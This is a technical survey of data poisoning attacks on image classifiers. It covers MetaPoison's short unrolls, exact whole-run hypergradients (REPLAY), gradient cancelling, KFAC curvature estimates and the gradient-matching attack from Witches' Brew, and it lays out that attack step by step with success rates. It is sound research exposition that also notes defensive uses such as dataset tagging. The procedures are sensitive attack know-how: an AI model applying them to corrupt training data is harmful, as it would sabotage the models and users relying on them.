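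The claim about exponential error comes from Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. They train for many steps but differentiate through only the last $K$. If the training loss curves upwards by at least $\mu>0$ in every direction, the error in the hypergradient is at most

$$C\,\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^K}{\alpha\mu}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the other derivatives. MetaPoison's surrogates, however, train on the poisons for only two steps in total, from weights in the middle of training, and the loss of a deep network does not curve upwards in every direction. The exponential decline disappeared in one of Shaban and colleagues' own tests when they removed the regularization that kept the weights near a fixed point. They also compared the two approaches on a task that involved learning to recognize characters from single examples.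 Training for 50 steps and differentiating through the last one gave 97.7% accuracy, against 96.6% for training only one step.

Even where the theorem applies, two steps can miss most of a poison's effect. Near a minimum, $K$ steps capture only a share

$$1-(1-\alpha h)^K$$

of the long-run effect on the weights in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$. In the earlier ridge example, with $h=3$ and a step size of 0.1, two steps give $d\theta/dx=-0.057$, about half the true value of $-0.111$. If the curvature were 0.01, they would capture 0.2%. A short look-ahead therefore gives too little weight to flat directions, along which training can move the weights furthest in the long run.

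*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) reports a related bias in tuning learning rates. A small learning rate lowers the loss at once by damping noise in steep directions, but it slows progress in flat directions, where the benefit comes later. Even with a look-ahead of 100 steps, tuning produced learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. The bias could be much smaller for poisons, which change the direction of training steps more than their length.

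The numerical argument refers to Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*. Their rounding errors arose from running training backwards, as back-gradient optimization also does. They fixed the problem by storing the lost digits, and a method that keeps every intermediate set of weights avoids it. They also describe how training becomes chaotic at high learning rates, so that the gradient poorly predicts the effect of all but the smallest changes. Any long unroll can have this second problem.

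Long unrolls can go wrong in simpler problems too. In *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026) prove that the error in the derivative can grow over the first steps before it shrinks, even as the weights steadily approach the solution. They address this by leaving the early steps out of the differentiation. Like the theorem of Shaban and colleagues, this supports training for a long time and differentiating through only the last steps. MetaPoison does not do this.

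*Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues, 2018) provides the evidence for the claim about overfitting. It tuned a linear transformation of image features and found that fewer inner steps gave better accuracy on new images. However, its method was overfitting to a small validation set, whereas poisons overfit to a surrogate's weights. MetaPoison's own test of $K$ did not find that fewer steps worked better. One step was clearly worse than two, two to nine steps gave about the same success rate, and twelve did slightly better. If a small $K$ protected the poisons from overfitting, success should have declined as $K$ grew. The ensemble probably provides most of that protection.

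Using two steps therefore seems a sensible way to save compute, and researchers who use unrolling to choose training data have reached similar settings. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) learns which texts are most useful for training a language model. It also uses several inner models and resets them periodically, and two steps worked about as well as four or eight. *NoiseRater* (2026) applies the idea to image generators. Its seven-step unroll failed to converge to a useful result, but the researchers had not retuned the outer learning rate for it. These comparisons cover only short unrolls. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) warns that differentiating through only a few steps causes significant bias in large problems, and proposes an unbiased estimate instead.

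MetaPoison's look-ahead loss was also a poor guide to how well the poisons would work. In a test with a 10% budget, it fell from about 9 to about 4 over the first 25 updates and then levelled off. It never went below zero, so on average two steps of training on the poisons did not give the target the adversarial label. Yet many victims trained to the end on those poisons misclassified the target, and the attack kept getting stronger for up to 200 updates. An attacker who wants to optimize the final outcome directly has to differentiate through much more of the training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to compute these gradients exactly, over thousands of steps and for models with billions of weights.

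## Differentiating through a whole training run

MetaPoison's look-ahead covers only two steps of training. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues computed exact hypergradients over complete runs and changed the training to make those gradients useful. They used the method to choose training data, set learning rates and poison an image classifier.

### Working backwards through saved states

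A training step updates everything the optimizer keeps track of, which includes the weights and often a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Together these make up the optimizer's state, $s_t$. With perturbations $\delta$ in the training data, each step has the form

$$s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,\delta),\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1$$

where $h_t$ includes the batch, the augmentation and the learning rate used at step $t$. The attacker's loss $\mathcal{A}$ depends on the final state $s_T$. Let $u_t$ be the gradient of $\mathcal{A}$ with respect to $s_t$, which tells how $\mathcal{A}$ would change if someone nudged the state at step $t$ and let the rest of training run as before. The chain rule gives

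$$u_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\!\top}u_{t+1},\qquad \nabla_\delta\mathcal{A}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}u_{t+1}$$

The attacker first trains the model and saves every state, then works back one step at a time from $u_T$, the adversarial gradient at the end of training, adding up the contributions. A poison contributes directly only at the steps whose batch contains it. Back-gradient optimization uses the same chain rule but recovers the states by running training backwards, which not every optimizer allows.

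This step-wise method needs the intermediate results of only one training step at a time. Standard differentiation software would store the result of every operation in the whole training program. According to Engstrom and colleagues, that takes terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The step-wise method's saved states also require a lot of storage. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one state with momentum takes up roughly 90 megabytes and 2,000 take up 180 gigabytes.

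### Saving a few states and recomputing the rest

Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm saves only some of the training states and retrains from them to recover the others. It splits the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then splits the last segment in the same way, and repeats this until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. After differentiating through those states, it deletes the ones it no longer needs and moves to the stretch before them.

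Take a run with eight states, $s_0$ to $s_7$, and $k=2$. The calculation needs the states in the order $s_7, s_6, \dots, s_0$.

| Training steps run | States in memory | States used, in order |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ to $s_4$, $s_4$ to $s_6$, $s_6$ to $s_7$ (7 steps) | $s_0, s_4, s_6, s_7$ | $s_7, s_6$ |
| $s_4$ to $s_5$ (1 step) | $s_0, s_4, s_5$ | $s_5, s_4$ |
| $s_0$ to $s_2$, $s_2$ to $s_3$ (3 steps) | $s_0, s_2, s_3$ | $s_3, s_2$ |
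| $s_0$ to $s_1$ (1 step) | $s_0, s_1$ | $s_1, s_0$ |

REPLAY runs 12 training steps instead of seven and never holds more than four states. The memory saving grows with the length of the run. For a run with $n$ states, it stores at most $k\log_k n$ at once and runs at most $n\log_k n$ steps. With 1,024 states and $k=2$, it holds 11 states at once and runs 5,120 steps, about five times as many as ordinary training. With $k=32$, it holds 63 states but runs only 1,984 steps, about twice the ordinary number.

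The method works only if retraining reproduces exactly the same states, so the attacker must fix the order of the images, the augmentation and every other random choice. This gives the exact hypergradient for that one run. A victim's run will involve different random choices, so the attack can still overfit to the surrogate.

### Why an exact gradient can be useless

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the gradients were often infinite and generally didn't help optimization. Each step backwards multiplies $u_t$ by another matrix, so small effects can compound. If every step stretched some direction by 1%, 2,000 steps would stretch it by a factor of more than 400 million. Even a finite gradient may be misleading when training is chaotic, as Maclaurin and colleagues had found at high learning rates.

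Metasmoothness measures how steadily the trained model responds. The researchers pick a random direction in pixel space and train three times with the same random choices: on the original data, on data shifted a little in that direction, and on data shifted twice as far. Call the resulting values of weight $j$ $\theta_j^{(0)}$, $\theta_j^{(1)}$ and $\theta_j^{(2)}$. The score is

$$\hat S=\sum_j w_j\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta_j^{(1)}-\theta_j^{(0)}\big)\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta_j^{(2)}-\theta_j^{(1)}\big),\qquad w_j=\frac{|\theta_j^{(2)}-\theta_j^{(0)}|}{\sum_i|\theta_i^{(2)}-\theta_i^{(0)}|}$$

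A weight raises the score if it moves the same way both times and lowers it if it reverses. Weights that end up further from where they started count for more. The maximum score is 1. If training were so erratic that the three runs ended at unrelated weights, the expected score would be about 0. The measurement doesn't use hypergradients, so errors in computing them can't distort it, but it tests only one direction from one starting dataset.

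Engstrom and colleagues measured the score for many versions of ResNet-9, a small nine-layer network, while shifting the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Standard versions scored poorly. Three changes to the network consistently helped:

- making the layers wider;
- placing batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the batch, before the activation function instead of after it;
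- scaling down the output of the last layer.

Batch size also mattered. The smoothest versions lost a little accuracy, but hypergradients were more effective in them than in the other versions at raising the loss on held-out images. This is better evidence for the measure than the score alone.

### Lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10

The poisoning experiment was an availability attack, with no target image and no trigger. Engstrom and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images for the attacker and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 training images, a poison budget of 2.5%. These were the first 1,000 after shuffling, so they came from all the classes.

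Each update began with new random weights and a new shuffle of the data. The attacker trained a model on the current poisons, used REPLAY to differentiate its loss on a batch of validation images, and moved every value in the poisons by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. Because the random choices changed at every update, the poisons had to work across many runs. MetaPoison uses its 24 surrogates for the same purpose.

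The poisons were not clean-label. Their pixels only had to stay within the valid range for an image, so they could look nothing like the originals. The attack also optimized the labels, which could become any probability distribution over the ten classes.

Accuracy on the test images fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. A 14-point drop is large for an attack with a 2.5% budget. Engstrom and colleagues note that earlier attackers had struggled to lower a deep network's accuracy by more than the share of data they controlled. Engstrom and colleagues also reran gradient cancelling, the strongest earlier attack, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point, to about 91%.

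A victim would probably not use the modified network, so the researchers also trained a standard version on data containing the finished poisons. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the damage carried over. The victim was still a closely related network trained on the same clean images, so the test is only weak evidence of how the poisons would affect unfamiliar architectures. The set-up is also partly unclear, because the main text gives 12 epochs of training and an output scaled down by a factor of ten, while the appendix lists 18 epochs and a factor of eight.

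### Earlier attacks on overall accuracy

Before exact hypergradients, the main alternative for deep networks was total gradient descent ascent. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) based this attack on the implicit formula with the inverse Hessian. The attack alternates between one update of the attacker and 20 training steps of the victim model. At each attacker update, it approximates the inverse-Hessian product at the model's current weights. A second neural network produces the poisons from real images and their labels, so the attacker can generate thousands at once by adjusting that network's weights.

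With poisons equal to 3% of the clean training set, the attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 2.05 points. On the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, back-gradient optimization lowered a small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points, while the new attack lowered it by 1.11 points. Lu and colleagues call their attack clean-label because the labels stay fixed. They pretrained the second network to reproduce its input so that the poisons would resemble real images, but the attacker's loss did not penalize differences from the originals.

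Gradient cancelling avoids differentiating through training. In Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker first corrupts a trained model's weights directly to get a set $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ with low accuracy. The attacker then looks for poisons that would make training stop there, by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\big\|\,g_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{\text{bad}})+r\,g_{\text{poison}}(\theta_{\text{bad}})\,\big\|_2^2$$

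The two vectors are the average training gradients on the clean images and on the poisons, and $r$ is the number of poisons per clean image. If the sum is zero, a gradient descent step from $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ leaves the weights unchanged. But a victim who starts from random weights is not guaranteed to reach $\theta_{\text{bad}}$.

An attacker with a small poisoning budget cannot reach some bad weights, whatever the poisons look like. In two-class logistic regression, the loss flattens out for examples the model already classifies confidently, so one poison can contribute at most about 0.28 toward cancelling the clean data's gradient along the direction of the weights. If that gradient has an inner product of 0.14 with the bad weights, the attacker needs at least half as many poisons as clean images. A similar lower limit on the number of poisons applies to deep networks. For the ResNet-18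 weights that Lu and colleagues chose, the limit is roughly one poison for every three clean images.

The attack still lowered accuracy when training did not reach the chosen weights. At 3% poisoning, far below that limit, ResNet-18 lost 13.73 points, compared with 21.69 points for the corrupted weights themselves. Gradient matching, adapted to the same goal, lowered accuracy by 6.01 points.

The result is much stronger than the fall of less than one point that Engstrom and colleagues measured. They attribute the gap to their requirement that poisons be valid images, which the original experiments did not impose. Lu and colleagues' own tests on MNIST are consistent with this explanation. Restricting the poisons to the range of the clean data cut the damage to logistic regression from 22.79 to 11.28 points, and to a convolutional network from 9.55 to 5.87. The advantage of exact hypergradients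 therefore depends on a realistic restriction, but Engstrom and colleagues' attack also optimized labels, whereas Lu and colleagues kept them fixed. No published comparison separates the benefit of better gradients from that of optimizing labels.

### Cheaper estimates of curvature

An approximate hypergradient may be good enough if it takes proper account of the curvature of the training loss. The implicit formula needs the product $H^{-1}b$, where $b$ is the adversarial gradient. A common shortcut replaces the inverse with the first few terms of a series:

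$$H^{-1}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-H)^k$$

The series converges if the curvature of the loss is above 0 and below 2 in every direction. Truncating the series gives too little weight to flat directions, as does a short look-ahead. Keeping only the first term replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and so ignores curvature.

Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, instead use KFAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately. For a layer with a weight matrix of size $d_1\times d_2$, it stores two small matrices. $A$, of size $d_2\times d_2$, records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $B$, of size $d_1\times d_1$, does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If $V$ is the part of $b$ that belongs to this layer, written as a matrix, then

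$$H^{-1}b\;\approx\;B^{-1}\,V\,A^{-1}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $A$ and $B$ have a million entries each, while the layer's exact Hessian has a trillion. The method applies damping to both matrices and ignores interactions between layers.

In a linear regression with 500 weights and 100 data points, the error in the inverse Hessian was 0.8% with KFAC, 14% with 50 terms of the series and 49% with the identity matrix. This problem suits KFAC unusually well, because KFAC's approximation equals the true Hessian apart from sampling error.

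In poisoning tests with a 3% budget, replacing the Hessian calculation in total gradient descent ascent with KFAC increased the damage to a small CIFAR-10 network from 2.04 to 3.44 percentage points and cut the running time from 21.5 to 6.2 hours. BOME, which avoids second derivatives, caused 2.15 points of damage. On MNIST, switching to KFAC increased the damage to a fully connected network from 1.48 to 3.99 points.

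A better hypergradient did not always give the best attack. Liao and colleagues also altered entire training sets so that models could learn little from them. Their method reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 42.33%, a much larger drop than an iterative estimate of the inverse Hessian produced. A simpler method that does not treat the problem as bilevel reduced accuracy to 32.71% in under half an hour. An attacker who controls all the data apparently doesn't need a careful model of training, but we can infer little from this about an attacker who can alter only 1% of the data.

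### Using whole-run gradients for clean-label attacks

REPLAY can differentiate any smooth function of the trained model, so an attacker could replace the validation loss with the loss for a target image or a trigger. The attacker would have to keep the labels fixed, hold every pixel change within $\varepsilon$ and preserve ordinary accuracy, whereas the original experiment tried to lower accuracy.

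The drop from 92% to 78% does not show how well this would work. A tight bound takes away most of the freedom those poisons had, but changing the prediction for one image is far easier than damaging thousands of predictions, and MetaPoison already changes single predictions with much cruder gradients.

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to craft clean-label poisons with a target image or a trigger using exact hypergradients through a whole training run. The regression attacks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues differentiate backwards through a fixed number of training steps, but they optimize the labels along with the inputs.

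The closest recent work on targeted changes, *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), uses influence-function approximations to compute small edits to existing training examples that should change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. *Infusion* reports that editing 0.2% of the training data on CIFAR-10 can be competitive with inserting explicit poisons, and that the edits transfer across architectures. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) is more cautious about the method, finding that the changes are reliable only in image models and that the effects shrink when transformers and language models train for longer.

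## Matching the gradient of the attacker's objective

An attacker who could break the clean-label rule would not need hypergradients, because adding the target image to the training set under the adversarial label would be enough. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues start from this case. Whenever the mislabelled image appeared in a batch, its gradient, which is the adversarial gradient, would be added to the training gradient. Correctly labelled images that produced the same gradient would move the weights in the same way.

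The attacker would therefore like the $P$ poisons to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{A}(\theta)$$

at all the weights $\theta$ that the victim passes through during training. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible, because the size of the gradients varies dramatically from one stage of training to another. They settle for the same direction, and they look for it at a single set of weights, those of a surrogate trained on clean data. Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the adversarial gradient at those weights and $g_{\text{poi}}(\delta)$ for the sum of the poisons' training gradients. The attacker minimizes

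$$\mathcal{B}(\delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_{\text{adv}},\,g_{\text{poi}}(\delta)\rangle}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\;\|g_{\text{poi}}(\delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, so the loss ranges from 0 to 2.

### A worked example

For example, suppose a model with two weights has an adversarial gradient of (3, 4), and an unaltered training image has the gradient (4, −3). Their inner product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the matching loss, 1 − cosine, is 1. A small training step on this image leaves the attacker's loss nearly unchanged.

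Now the attacker alters the pixels until the image's gradient is (4, 0). The inner product is 12 and the lengths are 5 and 4, so the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. A training step of size $\alpha$ on this image moves the weights by $-\alpha(4,0)$ and lowers the attacker's loss by about $12\alpha$, compared with about $25\alpha$ for a step of the same size on the mislabelled target.

The loss compares the adversarial gradient with the sum of the poison gradients, so no single poison has to match. If a second poison had the gradient (−1, 7), the sum of its gradient and the unaltered image's gradient (4, −3) would be (3, 4), which equals the adversarial gradient, even though the unaltered image does nothing to lower the attacker's loss.

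To change the pixels, the attacker differentiates $\mathcal{B}$ with respect to $\delta$. With $G$ as the mixed derivative of the poisons' training loss, and $c$ as the current cosine, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\delta\mathcal{B}=-\frac{1}{\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}\,G^{\top}\!\left(\frac{g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}-c\,\frac{g_{\text{poi}}}{\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}\right)$$

Without the second term in the brackets, this would be, up to a scaling factor, the implicit hypergradient with the identity matrix in place of the inverse Hessian. Gradient matching therefore does not use the curvature of the training loss. The second term comes from the cosine and removes the part of the change that would lengthen the poison gradient without turning it.

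### The published algorithm

The attacker needs a network already trained on clean data, the target image and the images to be altered. The procedure is then:

1. Compute the adversarial gradient. The surrogate's weights never change, so this gradient stays the same throughout.
2. Choose $P$ training images from the class of the adversarial label.
3. Give each image a random perturbation within the bound $\varepsilon$.
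4. Randomly shift and flip the images as a victim's augmentation would, compute $\mathcal{B}$, and differentiate it back to the pixels.
5. Change the pixels with one step of signed Adam, then cut back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the attack has taken 250 steps.
7. Start again from step 3 with new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest loss.

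Adam is a standard optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. The signed version uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves about as readily as one with a large one. The step size shrinks during optimization. The attacker optimizes the poisons in batches.

The attack uses restarts because the problem is not convex and some random starts lead to better poisons than others. On ResNet-18, cutting the number of steps from 250 to 50 lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 40%.

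Gradient matching takes far less compute than MetaPoison because it uses one surrogate and differentiates only through the poisons' own loss. The attacker needs a network trained on similar data, but doesn't need to know the rest of the victim's training set. The surrogate doesn't have to be fully trained. Geiping and colleagues found that 20 epochs could be enough at a bound of 16, though at a bound of 8 a surrogate trained for longer gave better poisons.

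### Gradients from every layer

Feature collision looks only at the features that reach the last layer, whereas gradient matching uses the gradients of the weights in all the layers. A two-label classifier makes the difference easy to see. For an image $x$ with the adversarial label, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the other label. The gradient for the last layer's weights is $q(x)$ times the features $\phi(x)$, with a minus sign for the adversarial label's weights and a plus sign for the other label's. If the attacker matched the last layer alone, the cosine would therefore be

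$$\cos\Big(\sum_i q(x_i+\delta_i)\,\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\;\phi(x_t)\Big)$$

With one poison, this is feature collision, except that only the direction of the poison's features has to match the target's. With several poisons, it resembles Convex Polytope, because a positively weighted sum of their features has to point in the same direction as the target's features.

Unlike those two methods, matching gradients in the earlier layers also requires that training on the poisons change the feature extractor in the way that training on the mislabelled target would. This matters because feature collision is weak when the extractor can adjust.

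Geiping and colleagues examined the poisons' features in one victim model, trained on CIFAR-10 with a 4% poison budget. The features were distributed like those of clean images of the same class and did not collide with the target's. The attack evidently worked without feature collision, much as MetaPoison did in the fine-tuning example that Huang and Geiping plotted.

### Direction or size

The cosine ignores size, so a poison gradient can align perfectly with the adversarial gradient and still be too small to matter. The natural alternative is the squared distance $\|g_{\text{poi}}-g_{\text{adv}}\|^2$, which is smallest when the gradients match in both direction and size. The table compares the two measures for several possible poison gradients when the adversarial gradient is (3, 4).

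| Poison gradient | Cosine loss | Squared distance | Fall in the attacker's loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 0.4 | 17 | 12α |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 20.25 | 2.5α |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 25 | 50α |

The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has the best possible cosine loss, although (4, 0) helps the attacker nearly five times as much. Squared distance ranks these two correctly but puts (6, 8), the most useful of the four, behind both because it is longer than the adversarial gradient. Neither loss reliably predicts the effect of a single step.

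The argument for the cosine is that gradient sizes measured at the surrogate's weights won't hold for the rest of the victim's training. On ResNet-18, replacing the cosine with the squared distance lowered Geiping and colleagues' success rate from 91.25% to 61.25%, with standard errors of about six and ten percentage points respectively.

Thin networks are an exception. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of channels in the first block of a ResNet-18, normally 64, and found that the squared distance worked better than the cosine loss below 16 channels. The cosine loss became more effective as width increased, but the squared distance did not. The researchers suggest that the cosine loss can exploit the greater capacity of wider networks, but they did not test this explanation.

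In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that gradient size matters more generally. A trained model already classifies the images chosen for poisoning correctly, so their gradients start out small. It gives the target's adversarial label a low probability, so the target's gradient for that label is large. In the two-label example, a poison with $q=0.01$ and a target with $q=0.99$ have last-layer gradients that differ in size by a factor of 99, if their feature vectors have the same length. Such small poison gradients may not outweigh those of the clean images.

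Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied the squared distance by the cosine loss. Adding them would not work well, because the squared distance is usually above 10,000 on ResNet-18 while the cosine loss never exceeds 2. They tested the product on a harder task than getting a single target image misclassified. The attacker had ten photographs of a particular car and wanted victim models to misclassify it in about 90 other photographs, taken from different angles.

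| Attack success rate | Cosine | Squared distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target image, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45% | 19% | 52% |
| Car from new angles, CIFAR-10, small ConvNet | 30.38% | 75.43% | 76.48% |
| Car from new angles, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| Car from new angles, 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 48.41% | 16.53% | 56.16% |

The squared distance beat the cosine loss on the car even with a full-width ResNet-18, so network width can't be the whole explanation. The cosine loss did better on the ImageNet subset. The product of the two beat either loss alone in every row, but its lead over the cosine loss for a single target is only seven points over 100 trials, which could easily be chance. The case for adding gradient size to the loss therefore remains weak for the standard attack on one image, but it is much stronger when the attacker wants the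 effect to carry over to new pictures of the same object.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues tuned the attack on one set of cases and reported results on another. They tested it on ten random cases with eight new victim models each, whereas earlier researchers had often picked particular pairs of classes, such as birds and dogs. The victims had the same architecture as the surrogate and were trained for 40 epochs with augmentation.

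At a 1% budget and a bound of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials on ResNet-18, with a standard error of about four percentage points, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, but tuning may explain part of it. Huang and Geiping had tuned MetaPoison for a bound of 8 plus a colour change, and the comparison used their original program with larger models added. On the six-layer network, MetaPoison overfitted at a bound of 32, so its reported 35% success rate there comes from a run with a bound of 16.

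Accuracy on other images hardly moved. In one comparison it was 92.22% without poisons and 92.08% with them.

The tighter bound of 8 makes the task much harder. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark of 100 fixed cases, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time when both the surrogate and the victim were ResNet-18. An attacker who needs the smaller perturbations to stay unnoticed loses about half the success rate, although the two figures come from different sets of cases.

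Raising the budget did little for a single target. Success was 90% at a budget of 1%, 95% at 4% and 90% again at 6%. Several targets at once were another matter:

| Number of target images | Poison budget | Success rate per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 65% |
| 4 | 1% | 36.25% |
| 4 | 4% | 65% |
| 16 | 4% | 18.12% |

Geiping and colleagues chose the targets at random, so the targets' adversarial gradients had little in common, and each target in effect received a smaller share of the poisons. A larger budget did not fully make up for this. Four targets with a 4% budget had as many poisons per target as one target with a 1% budget, but the success rate was still 25 percentage points lower.

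### Easy and hard targets

Ten cases are a small sample when targets differ so much. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching against the first 100 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, with each of the nine possible adversarial labels. Over these 900 attacks on ResNet-18, each tested on eight victim models, the average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely. In 58.67% of the attacks all eight victims gave the adversarial label, while in 17.44% fewer than 40% did. If the same proportions held for all classes, ten randomly drawn cases would have about a 15% chance of including none of these harder ones.

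Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell hard targets from easy ones without running an attack. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded, after each of 40 epochs, whether each model classified each target image correctly. Images that the models classified correctly early and consistently were harder to attack. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 aeroplanes that the models classified correctly most often, compared with 93.83% for the 50 they classified correctly least often.

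The second figure probably overstates the attack's effect. Across all ten classes, a clean model already gave the adversarial label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label. The score also predicts success less well for typical images than for extreme ones. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, its correlation with success was only −0.14, and the relationship did not hold on TinyImageNet.

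Another of their measures of poisoning difficulty uses the same idea as gradient matching. It is the smallest step size at which a single step from the clean weights, against the adversarial gradient, makes the model give the adversarial label. A larger step size should mean that poisoning is harder. For aeroplanes, the hardest adversarial label needed an average step of 0.119 and had a 57% success rate, while the easiest needed 0.105 and had a 74% success rate. The hardest label needed the larger step, as expected, in eight of the ten classes. Horses were a clear exception, since their easiest label needed the larger step.

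An average success rate of 80% or 90% is therefore a poor guide to the danger to a particular image. An attacker can do better than the average when free to choose among many targets, but may do far worse when a specific, easily recognized image must be misclassified.

### Results on ImageNet

Earlier attacks on networks trained from scratch took too much computation to run on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Gradient matching needs only one trained network, so Geiping and colleagues used public pretrained weights instead of training a surrogate. They trained the victim models from random weights on the whole poisoned dataset. In one successful case, altered pictures of Labrador retrievers made a new model classify an otter as a Labrador.

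On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases (80%). Each case had only one victim because training on ImageNet is slow. This result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Attacks at a budget of 0.1% also worked on ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2, a compact network designed for phones.

No ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images, so a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 images, covers roughly half of the adversarial class. At 0.1%, the attacker alters practically every image in that class. The experiments show that the method works at ImageNet's scale, but not that it would work for an attacker who controls only a few images of the class.

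### The same idea in dataset condensation

A few months before *Witches' Brew*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, had used a very similar loss for a harmless purpose. They wanted a handful of synthetic images that could stand in for a large training set. This too is a bilevel problem, and unrolling the training was too expensive. They instead made the synthetic images' gradient match that of the real data:

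$$\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t}D\big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_S(\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_T(\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the synthetic set, $T$ is the real one, and $D$ is the sum of cosine distances computed separately for each output channel of each layer. A small network trained on ten synthetic images per class reached 44.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% when trained on all the real images. On handwritten digits, training on one synthetic image per class gave 91.7% accuracy.

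The expectation runs over random starting weights $\theta_0$ and the sum over successive training steps, so the condensed images' gradients have to match at many different weights, whereas *Witches' Brew* requires a match at only one. Condensation also has to reproduce everything a model would learn from the real data, while a poisoner needs to change only one prediction. But condensed images have no perturbation bound and don't have to look like anything recognizable, whereas poisons must stay within a few pixel values of real photographs.

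Dataset condensation also raises the question of whether to match the direction or size of gradients. In *Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2022) point out that a network soon memorizes a very small synthetic set, after which its gradients are close to zero and their direction is useless. They therefore added the distance between the gradients to the cosine loss. This problem affects poisons less because the victim also trains on tens of thousands of clean images, but the model can still memorize the poisons.

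In earlier privacy research, Geiping helped show that an attacker who sees only the gradient from a private training image can often reconstruct the image by searching for pixels that give a gradient in the same direction. Gradient matching with one poison and no perturbation bound is the same search, so it can recreate the target image under the adversarial label. The bound forces the attacker to find a poison that gives a similar gradient without looking like the target.

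### What later researchers did with it

Gradient matching became the usual starting point for clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) call it the "current gold standard" for both targeted and backdoor poisoning, but note that it needs several hundred poisons to reliably change the prediction for one CIFAR-10 image. Their method keeps the gradient-matching loss but replaces the randomly chosen photographs with generated images that are already close to effective poisons. While generating these images, it matches each one's gradient separately instead of matching the sum. In 2026, Han and colleagues still included gradient matching among the three clean-label attacks they used to test their defence.

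Gradient matching can also help protect data. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) uses it to mark a dataset so that its owner can later tell whether someone trained a model on it. The owner generates images of random noise, called keys, and assigns each a random label. Gradient matching then alters a small part of the dataset so that models trained on it tend to give the keys those labels. A model trained on other data would do so only by chance, which allows an exact statistical test.

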